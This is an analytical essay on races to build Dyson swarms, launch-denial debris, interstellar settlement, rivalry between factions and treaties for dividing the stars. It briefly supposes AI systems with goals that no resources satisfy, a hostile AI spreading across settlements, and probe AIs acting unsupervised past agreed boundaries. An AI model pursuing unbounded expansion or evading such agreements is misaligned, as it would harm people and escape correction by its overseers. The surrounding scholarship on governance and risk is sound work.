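He also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines. To overtake the world's $400 trillion within nine months, it would have to double that capital every month. He first estimated a doubling time of about a year, but now thinks faster growth is more plausible.

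### How a short lead becomes a large gap

Stone's argument about the Sun gives one reason the leader might take almost everything. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, most of Mercury's mass is mined in the last 4 of 31 years, because each new solar collector powers more mining. A faction could therefore look unimportant for decades and then control most of the Sun's output within a few years. Stone estimates that by the time a builder has a thousandth of a full swarm, at least 80% of the construction time has passed.

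He also estimates how fast the cost of catching up would rise. A first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of this growth, and 150 times after five. If the first mover had started with $500 million, a rival that reacted four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up.

The size of the gap depends on the lead and the doubling time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a square kilometre of collectors provides enough power to mine material for hundreds more in five years, so once growth is under way the area doubles about every eight months. Stone puts the doubling time at roughly five years, but that is the time Armstrong and Sandberg allow for processing each batch. The illustrative table starts with one square kilometre and assumes steady doubling until the collectors surround the Sun at Mercury's distance.

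| Doubling time | Time to build the full swarm | Size of a rival one year behind, compared with the leader | Size of a rival five years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 0.02% | has not started |
| 8 months | 37 years | 35% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 55 years | 50% | 3% |
| 5 years | 276 years | 87% | 50% |

At the eight-month rate, a one-year lead isn't enough to dominate. If both factions kept building until they had used all the sunlight, the leader would have about three quarters of it. A five-year lead would give it more than 99%. In Stone's main scenario, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them begins turning what it mines into solar panels that power more mining. The scenario assumes that this company's claims and equipment put it about five years ahead of anyone else.

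A leader with a smaller advantage would have to use force to keep its rival out. Stone expects the leader to have many options, including lasers and projectiles, though he doesn't work out how such a war would go.

One side could build solar collectors closer to the Sun than its rival's, putting the rival's in the shade. The rival could respond by moving closer still, until the collectors melted or became too hard to cool. Stone thinks the best design might win this contest, which makes a lasting balance between several owners less likely.

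But shading could help a latecomer as much as a leader. At a tenth of the leader's distance from the Sun, a latecomer could in principle block all the leader's sunlight with 1% of the leader's collecting area, if the leader allowed the construction to continue. The latecomer would need materials that withstand more heat, because a flat black collector there would reach about 1,680 kelvin, close to the melting point of iron. These figures are also illustrative.

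### Doubts about the head start

One critic of Stone's model doubted that any faction would get a long lead. Machines that can replicate in space could presumably do so on Earth, so everyone with the technology would already be racing to expand, and nobody would accept a year's delay because it would be decisive. Stone replied that a weaker power might give up competing on Earth and put all its resources into expanding in space, especially if it already had mines there or its rivals were struggling to survive.

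The critic is probably right about rivals who have the same technology and can see what the others are doing. But rivals may not get the technology at the same time. If industry doubled every month, a faction three months late would have an eighth as much as the leader.

Another critic suspected that growth on Earth would produce a winner before space mattered. Stone was open to this. If the critic was right, the second stage would be less important, but the contest would still end before anyone left for the stars.

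Secrecy seems the weakest part of the argument. Stone gives only about a 20% chance that a builder could pass off the early work as ordinary asteroid mining, and doubts that it could do so for long. A critic compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith who would have to become a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. Heat would also make a growing swarm detectable. At a thousandth of full size, it would give off about three million times as much heat as Earth (an illustrative figure).

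### How long a swarm would take

Stone thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. He calls the second range a subjective opinion, based mostly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Other estimates are very different. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a swarm based around Mars that within fifty years could match humanity's 2019 power consumption of 18.35 trillion watts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

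Heat may slow the disassembly of Mercury. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan eventually sends a significant fraction of the Sun's power to the planet. If all of it turned into heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. To keep the machinery from melting, the builders would have to use much less power, which would add decades to millennia to the work. By the blog's method, lifting the whole planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, near the highest melting point of any known material, and 850 years at 2,000 kelvin.

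The objection is serious for anyone who wants all of Mercury, but the lightest possible swarm needs less than a thousandth of the planet. At 2,000 kelvin, the builders could lift that much in less than two years, even if half the material were useless (again an illustrative figure). The blog also suggests mining asteroids, which are spread out and can lose heat more easily. The main asteroid belt contains about 12 times the mass of the lightest swarm.

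Limits like these would help rivals catch up, because a leader whose mines are overheating has to slow its growth while a smaller competitor can keep doubling.

### Leaving before the swarm is finished

A faction that expects to lose the race within the solar system might try to leave for another star. Stone imagines two factions around 2040, one that heads for Alpha Centauri and one that first builds a swarm around the Sun. He expects the swarm builders to win. Without a swarm, the departing faction would struggle to make the trip in much less than a century. It might use lasers to push its craft and slow it down on arrival, but the swarm builders could block them.

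The swarm's builder could also overtake the early craft. As an illustration, suppose the swarm takes 31 years to build and then launches a probe to Proxima at 0.9c. The probe arrives less than 36 years after the race began, so a craft that left at the start has to average at least 0.12c to get there first. A century-long trip averages only 0.04c. Even if the early craft won, its young settlement would face a neighbour with the energy output of a whole star. Whoever controlled the Sun would therefore probably control the nearest stars too, unless the settlers could hide their destination.

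This reasoning assumes that one builder can exclude its rivals from the Sun's energy. If several factions own large parts of the swarm, each can launch fast probes, and the contest moves to other stars.

### Whether debris could close the way to space

A faction that had already left might try to stop others from following. Fin Moorhouse's study, Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), examines whether debris around Earth could prevent launches, by accident or by design. In his model, the expected number of fatal collisions on the way up is

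E[C] = nσvT

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area that the rocket presents to them, v their speed relative to the rocket, and T the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e^(−E[C]).

Moorhouse uses the record of satellite collisions to estimate that about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments pass through each square metre per second, which is their density n times their speed v. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to cross the most crowded region, so the chance of a collision is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one launch lost in every two million. The risk is low because the rocket is exposed so briefly. He compares a launch to running across a highway, and a satellite's life to driving along it for days among cars going both ways.

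Debris could become much worse without anyone intending it. In Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments that cause further collisions, and the number of objects grows out of control. Moorhouse represents this with

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here N is the number of objects in orbit, L the number launched per year, λ the share that leaves orbit each year, and β the rate at which collisions create new ones. Once N exceeds λ/β, debris keeps growing even if all launches stop. With estimates of 0.05 for λ and one in a million for β, that threshold is 50,000 objects, two and a half times the 20,000 he starts with. He stresses that better dodging or stronger shields could lower β, and that cleaning up debris would raise λ. He thinks that after a large industrial expansion, a runaway increase within ten years is more likely than not if cleanup and avoidance don't improve much and operators keep breaking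 disposal rules.

Even that would not trap anyone on Earth. In a very pessimistic case, Moorhouse assumes that space is 500,000 times as dangerous as today. The expected number of fatal collisions per launch is then 0.25, so 78% of rockets get through and each successful launch costs about 28% more. A typical satellite in the same orbits would suffer about 100 fatal collisions a year, and so would last less than four days. The greater danger to peace is therefore the loss of satellites that detect missile launches and verify arms agreements. Moorhouse fears that losing them could make a first strike more appealing.

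He worries more about deliberate obstruction but thinks it would be difficult. Other countries would probably notice the preparations and intervene, and better shielding could let rockets through even very large amounts of debris. The culprit would also need to have a self-sufficient base beyond Earth first, or it would trap itself on Earth with everyone else. He thinks obstructing launches from the Moon would be even less practical. He did not study other ways of stopping launches, and accepts that some could be much more effective. A faction that could outgrow its rivals would not need to stop them from launching.

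### What has begun by late 2026

Companies are already planning to collect solar power in orbit on a large scale, mostly to run computers. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star.

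The FCC approved SpaceX's Starmind project on 25 November. Marcia Smith reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the planned satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Nine companies, five of them American, have plans for orbital data centres, and the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's application.

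In October, Google launched into orbit a refrigerator-sized prototype with four of its AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). It has since booked a heavy rocket from Blue Origin for more satellites in the same programme, Project Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a version of Nvidia's AI hardware redesigned for space. The hardware has 72 graphics processors, according to *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026).

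SpaceX may never launch most of the satellites it has permission for. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects it to launch a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal requires thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared only about 145 for its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. These figures don't depend on Canales's opinion, though he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the commission in the case.

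A completed Starmind would also seriously test the rules on debris. Its million satellites would be 20 times the number at which debris grows out of control in Moorhouse's simple model, so their safety would depend on reliable steering and disposal.

Asteroid mining is at an earlier stage. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx have brought asteroid samples back to Earth. Start-ups such as Karman+ and AstroForge have raised tens of millions of dollars, which might pay for exploratory craft but not for an industry. Other companies hope to put solar panels in Earth orbit and beam the power to the ground.

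SpaceX's planned constellation of a million orbital data centers would be far from a Dyson swarm. The Starmind satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and circle Earth at heights of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). If each were a solid square panel 75 metres wide, together they would intercept about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. Even a complete shell around Earth at those heights would receive less than a billionth. To collect much more, builders would have to put collectors in orbit around the Sun.

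They would also need machines that can make more collectors from material in space. Reaching a full swarm from a finished Starmind would take about 46 doublings, or less than four years if the machines doubled every month. Satellites built on Earth could not get there in any useful time. At 100 gigawatts a year, a rate that Canales examines and that far exceeds present launch capacity, matching the Sun's output would take nearly four quadrillion years. (All the comparisons with a swarm are illustrative.)

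## Whether expansion eases or sharpens rivalry among factions from Earth

If several factions share the Sun's energy, each can send craft to other stars. Expansion might then calm their rivalry by weakening the three causes of violence that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651. Having far more to share should weaken competition for gain, the chance to live apart should reduce quarrels over honour and opinion, and distance should reduce fear by making each faction harder to attack.

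### More resources

Wealth has two opposite effects on conflict. Assadi quotes the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observes that a rich neighbour is more tempting to rob, but that people value each extra dollar less as they get richer themselves. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly that value falls.

Suppose two factions each hold resources R, and one of them considers seizing what the other has. If its satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of its resources, success is worth

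ln(2R) − ln(R) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

A faction gains the same amount from success whether it starts with one star or a billion. If it instead values every star equally, success is worth R, so the gain grows as fast as the factions do.

The logarithmic faction also becomes more cautious as it grows, because it has more to lose. Let q be the chance that the attack ends in the attacker's own destruction, and measure R in multiples of the least it needs to survive. If it considers destruction no worse than bare survival, it should attack only if

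(1 − q) ln 2 > q ln R

For the faction that values every star equally, the condition is (1 − q)R > qR, which holds whenever q is below 50%. The table gives example values.

| Holdings of each faction (R) | Gain from success, logarithmic | Gain from success, every star equal | Highest risk worth taking, logarithmic | Highest risk worth taking, every star equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 10 | 23% | 50% |
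| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 1 million | 5% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.69 | 1 billion | 3% | 50% |

Most people seem to resemble the logarithmic faction, or to be satisfied with even less. Assadi calls this a contingent fact about modern human psychology, which may change. An AI system could have goals that no amount of resources satisfies. A human movement could too, if it valued every additional convert or happy life equally.

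Population growth could also cancel the benefit. Assadi warns that the present era of rising incomes may be a brief exception, because output from a fixed stock of resources must eventually stop growing while the population may not. Thirty doublings of a population would use up a billionfold increase in resources. At an illustrative rate of one copy each per month, digital minds would double thirty times in two and a half years.

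Even a faction with plenty may worry about its share. Suppose two factions start with 10 units of resources each, and expansion leaves one with 1,000 and the other with 3,000. The smaller is a hundred times richer than before, but it now faces a rival three times as strong. Its new wealth will reassure it only if it is confident that the rival will not attack.

The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković thinks abundance would at least remove the motive for plunder. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he points out that even if 99% of the galaxy's stars had owners, billions would remain undefended, and an invader would do better to take those. This is convincing for a faction that only wants more stars and can wait for distant ones. But in the first years of a race the nearby stars matter most, and fewer than a dozen star systems lie within ten light years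 of the Sun. Every faction from Earth would have reason to want them.

### Room to separate and safety through distance

Separation helps most when factions only want to be left alone. Ćirković expects people to alter their bodies, build new kinds of minds and develop incompatible ways of life whether or not anyone leaves Earth. Groups that came to hate each other could fight much more easily on one planet than across thousands of light years.

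Expansion helps much less when one faction objects to what another does at home. If a faction believes that its rival's society would cause suffering on a huge scale, the rival's departure makes matters worse, because nobody may be able to intervene later. One contributor to an online discussion in 2025 argued that strong defenses would protect a cruel regime from a just war as effectively as they protected everyone else. A faction that foresaw this might try to stop its rival from leaving.

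Settling space can cause a war. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, expects the first settlements to be extensions of countries on Earth. Some will later want independence, and the danger depends on whether they can gain it peacefully and what they do with it.

Distance protects people only after they have spread out across it, and factions from Earth all start around the same Sun. Although distance weakens attacks, it also makes reassurance harder, because each side has to guess whether an attack is coming.

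### The warnings from Deudney and Torres

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that advocates of settlement have hardly considered the new dangers it would create. According to Gottlieb, who reviews the book's case, Deudney identifies six:

- Space would offer new opportunities for increasingly violent war.
- Technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer them towards Earth.
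- Settlers might abandon the restraints that people on Earth place on dangerous technologies.
- Life in space could make totalitarian rule easier.
- Settlers would diverge in biology, culture and ideology until they were effectively aliens to each other.
- New technologies would bring dangers that nobody can yet name.

Deudney's list concerns settlement around the Sun. Torres, drawing on Deudney's work, extended the argument to other star systems in an article for the journal Futures and summarised it for Nautilus in 2018. Torres argues that different environments would push settlers' evolution in different directions, and that deliberate changes to bodies and brains would do so much faster. Settlers' languages, religions and political systems would diverge too. Eventually one population might doubt that another was conscious, and so feel no obligation towards it.

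Populations this different would have trouble trusting each other. Each would build defenses, which others might see as preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to an arms race even when both sides want peace.

Hobbes's remedy was a common authority strong enough to keep order, which he called the Leviathan. Torres doubts that any authority could respond quickly enough across interstellar distances. A message sent in 2018 to a planet of the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away, would arrive in 2038. A ship that left at the same time as the message and traveled at a quarter of light speed would arrive around the end of the century, and news of its arrival would reach Earth only around 2120.

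Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and concluded that a government can function if a message takes no more than about three months to reach its furthest territory and an army no more than about six. The limit on messages implies that a government could extend about three light-months from its capital, not the six that Gottlieb infers. The limit on armies is stricter, because an army travelling at a tenth of light speed would cover only about 3,200 AU in six months. That is a hundred times the distance to Neptune, so one government could police all the planets of the solar system, but not Proxima, which is 50 light-months away.

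Past empires may be a poor guide to a government run by machines, which could wait decades for a reply or give every settlement the same laws in advance. But it could enforce those laws only where settlers had brought them along or where it had enough force nearby.

Without an authority, settlers would have to rely on deterrence. Torres expects that to fail too, because a victim with billions of possible attackers could not tell whom to punish, and because defenses have often lagged behind new weapons. A population that merely feared a future attack might then strike first. The danger is smaller when there are few suspects or the rivals have dispersed.

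### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković objects that Torres gives far-future beings the motives of present-day humans. In his view, natural selection produced aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives, and minds that design and copy themselves would no longer have these traits. He accepts that such minds could still clash over goals and ideologies, but says that anyone who expects those clashes to cause wars has to show why.

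One answer is that fear can make a first strike worthwhile even for a faction with no aggressive impulses. Another comes from Ćirković's own paper. To argue that the future will not contain every conceivable set of values, he compares a machine built to make as many spaceships as possible with one built to make as many paperclips as possible. The spaceship maker would win any conflict and leave more descendants, so its values would spread. This selection favours those best at expanding and fighting. If it continues after biology, replacing evolution with engineering does not guarantee that peaceful motives will last.

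Ćirković is more persuasive about scale. Torres's journal article mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This rules out a galaxy-destroying weapon, but neighbouring systems could ruin each other's planets with far less energy.

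Ćirković also objects that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between nearby stars. He thinks long-lived people could manage the longer delays much as ancient empires managed their own. He would expect some of the consequences Torres describes only across a galaxy, where messages take millennia. By this reasoning, a colony on Mars would be no more likely than a community on Earth to become a hostile species. Kohler's estimate supports him on the solar system but not on the nearest stars, where even a short message takes more than ten times as long as the historical limit.

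He expects defenders in an interstellar war to have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentration of force, unless the attacker has vastly better technology. He considers so large a technological gap highly unlikely between factions of human origin. He may be right about mature settlements, but while industry is still doubling quickly, even a short lead could create such a gap.

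Ćirković thinks factions that want to spread a creed would usually broadcast it rather than fight, since sending ideas takes far fewer resources than sending an army. He notes that religions now rely on televangelists instead of crusaders. He also expects resistance to harmful ideas to improve, as protection against computer viruses has. Broadcasting would be less useful to a faction that wanted to stop its rival's behaviour rather than convert anyone.

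His last objection is moral. If diversity inevitably led to war, that would also justify suppressing it on Earth, and he holds that attempts to impose uniformity caused history's worst atrocities. This is a strong reason to be wary of Torres's Leviathan, but it doesn't show that diverse factions would trust each other.

Gottlieb answers most of Deudney's points by asking whether things would be any safer without settlement. He argues that people will probably build superintelligent AI before or during the settlement of space, so leaving Earth would not free it from any remaining restraint. Deflection stations spread around the solar system could reach dangerous asteroids sooner, which might outweigh the added risk of someone misusing the stations. He is less sure about war between diverging populations. He considers the *Expanse* novels, in which people born in the asteroid belt come to see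 Earth as foreign and bombard it with asteroids, and concedes that the problem may be real.

### Whether settlement lowers the risk of extinction

The usual argument for settling space as insurance is that a catastrophe would have to reach every settlement to end humanity. Gottlieb accepts this for disasters that strike one place at a time, such as asteroid impacts, but adds that other disasters, including a hostile AI, would probably spread to every settlement.

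A simple model shows how much that could be. Let c be the chance per century of a catastrophe that destroys every settlement at once, and u the chance that each settlement is lost separately. With n settlements, the chance of losing all of them in a century is

c + (1 − c)uⁿ

The illustrative table below uses 5% for c and 12% for u, and assumes that survivors always resettle what they have lost before the next century begins.

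| Settlements | Chance of extinction per century | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 6 centuries |
| 2 | 6.4% | 16 centuries |
| 3 | 5.2% | 19 centuries |
| 10 | 5.0% | 20 centuries |

The second settlement provides most of the benefit, and adding more cannot extend the average beyond 20 centuries unless the shared risk falls. Philosophers have debated a related problem. If the risk of extinction stays high, humanity's expected future is short, so surviving this century gains only a few more. Anyone who believes that the risk is high and that an immense future is at stake therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to fall. Settling space provides that reason only for disasters that stay local.

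War between settlements is a shared risk, and it could cancel the safety benefit of expansion. In the table, two settlements are safer than one as long as the shared risk, c, stays below about 15%. If rivalry between them added more than ten percentage points to the original 5%, humanity would be safer on one planet. A war adds to c only if it destroys both sides completely, which becomes less likely as settlements multiply and disperse.

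Torres favours a "maximin" rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and argues that the prospect of a catastrophic war in space rules out settlement. But the worst outcome of staying on Earth is extinction, so under this rule people should stay only if an endless war would be worse than extinction. Gottlieb tentatively concludes that people should settle space, though he has little confidence in some of his assumptions.

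### Secure holdings make the race more valuable

Strong defenses might bring peace to a settled galaxy but make the race to settle it more dangerous. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The owners might sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

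Defensive advantages on Earth have never lasted. Castles and trenches protected their owners until somebody invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space could be different because technology may eventually reach its limits, after which no new weapons would be invented. The owners of stars might not change either, since people who never died, or AI systems that kept their goals, could hold the same stars for the same purposes as long as the stars lasted.

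A faction could achieve permanent security in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next twenty, and those years to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A settlement could secure a star in the same way, using each stage of construction to protect the next.

Wiblin expects a stable patchwork of territories with little waste in the long run, because even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. But he also expects a land grab lasting a few million years to determine who owns nearly everything. The winners would then hold their territory for vastly longer than the land grab lasted.

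In the contest model from the debate about racing, two equal factions competing for a prize worth V each spend V/4. If the winner expects to keep only a tenth of the star's eventual value before somebody takes it away, each spends V/40. In this illustrative case, making holdings secure would multiply spending on the race by ten. If holdings were insecure, factions would not save the difference, because they would have to spend resources on defending and recapturing them later. Strong defense therefore moves much of the competition into the initial race.

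The rules of the race would also lock in whatever inequality existed when it began. MacAskill notes that "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at that moment, and that an auction would favour whoever was richest. A faction that is catching up would therefore want to delay the race, while one that is losing its lead would want to start it at once.

### Keeping values other than expansion

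Competition can force a way of life on people who would never have chosen it. Assadi's example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Pure expanders might displace other settlers in the same way.

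Assadi argues that a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong and lasting advantage for defenders could prevent this. Only the defensive advantage requires nobody's agreement. For example, the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection ended when ships improved, which shows that such an advantage can be temporary.

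If competition is bound to decide the future when all three safeguards are missing, the chance that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defense)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. For example, if a world government and strong cooperation each have a 30% chance and strong defense has an 80% chance, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 10%. Lowering the chance of strong defense to 50% raises it to about 25%. (These are illustrative values, not Assadi's.)

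In a 2025 talk, a philosopher distinguished two ways in which competition can defeat good values. In some races, everyone wastes resources that they would all prefer to keep, and the philosopher was optimistic that the rivals could solve this by agreement. In others, the rivals care only about expanding and would have no reason to agree to limits on waste or weapons. The philosopher concluded that the best futures probably require some way to stop such factions from arising or growing strong, but warned that any authority able to do this could become tyrannical or halt progress.

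One person who replied to the talk thought it exaggerated the danger. They put the chance that space favours defense at about 80%, because whoever reaches a star first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources. On that estimate, leaving pure expanders unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. They acknowledged a major objection, that the most efficient structures, such as Dyson swarms, may be too immobile to survive.

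The 20% figure also leaves out the race to reach stars first. Defenses protect only the stars that a faction already holds, and pure expanders would keep whatever they reached first. If they took a tenth of the stars even when defense was strong, the expected loss would be 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28% (an illustrative extension). In a separate comment, the reply's author accepted that a race to launch could disadvantage anyone who wanted time to reflect.

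A faction with other values also has to keep enough territory to stay safe. Suppose an attacker needs five times the defender's resources to win, and a pure expander holds everything the defender doesn't. If the expander could use all its resources in one attack, the defender would need more than a sixth of the total. At a ratio of 20 to 1, it would need about 5%. Great distances would lower these illustrative thresholds, because resources from the far side of a galaxy would take tens of thousands of years to arrive. A faction that stopped expanding after its first star would still be taking a serious risk. It would be safer to follow the Eudaimonians' plan, expanding first and building the society it wanted only after the race.

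### Before departure, during the race and after settlement

Much of the disagreement comes from applying arguments about one period to another. Before factions leave for other stars, they are all close enough to attack one another. Deudney's warnings about war within the solar system apply to this period, as does the fear of being permanently excluded from the stars. But messages take hours at most, so the factions can still negotiate, inspect each other's weapons and submit to a common authority.

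Whether the promise of abundance keeps the peace in this period depends on how factions that expect a small share value additional stars. Suppose, again for illustration, that a faction expects to win only 1% of 10 billion stars, but could attempt a strike with a 10% chance of winning half of them and a 90% chance of being destroyed. If it values every star equally, peace is worth 100 million stars and the strike is worth 500 million on average, so it should strike. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, with zero set at a single star, peace is worth 18.4 and the strike only 2.2, so it should accept peace.

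During the race, abundance reduces rivalry over distant stars more than over the nearest ones, where a small delay can mean losing everything. No authority can keep up with the fastest craft, and new settlements are still weak. The winners will have strong defenses only later, so at this stage the prospect of them mainly increases the reward for arriving first. Pure expanders are also most dangerous during the race, because territory remains unclaimed.

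After settlement, the arguments of Wiblin and Ćirković are strongest, especially for distant and well-dispersed civilisations. Torres's account of divergence also applies mostly to this period, since populations need time to diverge that much. By then many would be hard to destroy, so the neighbours that differ most might also be the safest from each other. The dangerous exceptions are factions that already have incompatible values when they leave Earth, and neighbouring systems that still depend on swarms.

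These periods will begin at different times in different places. The settlers of Proxima could be secure while others were still racing for stars 1,000 light years away, and could use their own star's energy to join that race.

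## Agreements that would have to be made before departure

The factions would have to agree on rules before the race began. Suppose one launches a probe at 0.99c and its rivals find out a year later. A radio order to turn back, sent immediately, would not catch the probe until it was 99 light years from the Sun, too late if its target was any closer. A pursuing craft would take even longer to catch up, if it could at all, and the probe might not respond to the order anyway. Sandberg had this problem in mind when he warned against starting a race without good ground rules.

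*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) examines law enforcers chasing criminals through deep space and powerful groups trying to restrain weaker ones. It assumes that settlers can turn any new resources into more industry and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Escape is then fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size. A group that fears control can flee at a large fraction of light speed or claim as much territory as possible. A stronger group can expand first to prevent escape, so an authority that made its rules too late might have to join the race to enforce them.

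According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the deadline for these agreements is the departure of the first probe that could win a race or cause a catastrophe across the galaxy. Very slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, could safely leave earlier, but nobody knows yet how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous.

### What present law settles

*Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) calls the 1967 Outer Space Treaty the backbone of international space law. The treaty lets every state explore and use space, but Article II bars any state from making outer space or a celestial body its own by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. That wording is broad enough to cover other stars, so countries would need a new treaty to divide them among themselves.

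The treaty has no explicit rule on who owns material removed from a celestial body. Under the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, American citizens who commercially recover resources from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may own, use and sell them, subject to the country's international obligations. The act also disclaims any US sovereignty over celestial bodies. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, take the similar position that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". China and Russia have declined to join, according to the Stimson Center, which considers the wording on extraction problematic.

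Nobody has settled whether this distinction between a body and its contents still holds when someone takes the whole body. A company that dismantled an entire asteroid could argue that it owned all the material but had never claimed the asteroid. A faction that turned Mercury into solar collectors could make the same argument about a planet. There is also no rule on how much of the Sun's light one owner may take.

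The Outer Space Treaty's means of enforcement suit missions near Earth. Article VI makes states responsible for continuously supervising private missions, which no government could do from light years away. Article XII gives states a reciprocal right to visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not free-flying solar collectors or spacecraft. Article XVI lets a state withdraw with a year's notice. The treaty binds only states, so an AI system that answered to no government would have no obligations under it.

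Support for the existing framework may be weakening even for activities near Earth. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that Cold War institutions are no longer effective. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) finds that countries are becoming less willing to regard space as a commons, which makes the idea less useful as a basis for new rules.

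### Dividing the stars in advance

If every star had an owner before anyone left, no one would gain by arriving first. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and a supplement discusses how people might divide up space afterwards. One option is to distribute 10% of the resources immediately, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on.

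Suppose two factions agree to split all the stars within 100 light years. At the density Sandberg uses, 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, there are about 16,800. One faction draws a plane through the Sun and the other chooses a side, which gives the first a reason to make the halves equally valuable. Each gets about 8,400 stars. They agree to launch in 50 years, at 0.5c. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Before the launch date, each has to be able to check the following about the other:

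- It has not already launched anything.
- It has no hidden launchers or stores of energy.
- Its probes will go where it says they will, and carry no spare fuel for a change of course or speed.
- The AI on each probe will respect the boundary after it lands, and so will every machine it builds.

The difficulty of the second check depends on how small a self-replicating probe can be. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a 30-gram replicator launched at 0.5c, with a fusion rocket for braking, has a total launch mass of 20 kg. Its kinetic energy is about what humanity used in four hours in 2019. For a 500-ton replicator, the kinetic energy equals some 8,000 years of energy use at the 2019 rate, which nobody could store in secret. But a faction with a complete Dyson swarm could launch the small probe with about a billionth of a second of the Sun's output. Inspectors would therefore be most likely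 to find a secret programme before anyone had much industry in space.

The fourth check is harder still, because inspectors have to understand what an AI will do when nobody can supervise it, which they can't learn by counting rockets.

Now suppose one faction breaks the agreement on the day it is signed, by secretly sending a single probe at 0.5c to a star 10 light years away in the middle of its rival's half. The probe arrives after 20 years, spends b years building a swarm, and then launches copies at the rest of that half. The honest faction launches from the Sun w years after the secret probe left. The cheat reaches a given star first if

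r − s > v(20 + b − w)

where r is the star's distance from the Sun, s its distance from the captured star, and v the speed of the probes as a fraction of light speed. The left side can never exceed 10 light years, the distance between the two launch sites.

| What the honest faction does | Stars lost if the swarm takes 40 years | Stars lost if the swarm takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the secret launch and sends its own probes at once | 1 | 1 |
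| Sees construction begin, 30 years after the secret launch, and sends its probes then | 1 | about 3,700 |
| Notices nothing and waits for the agreed date | about 3,700 | nearly all 8,400 |

If the first to arrive keeps a star and one new swarm can supply thousands of probes, as the table has it, a secret probe gains its sender one star if the rival sees it leave and is ready to respond, but thousands if the rival isn't watching. A treaty could therefore survive some cheating if both sides kept launchers ready. But a side with launchers ready can also cheat at any moment, so each would have to let the other watch its launchers constantly.

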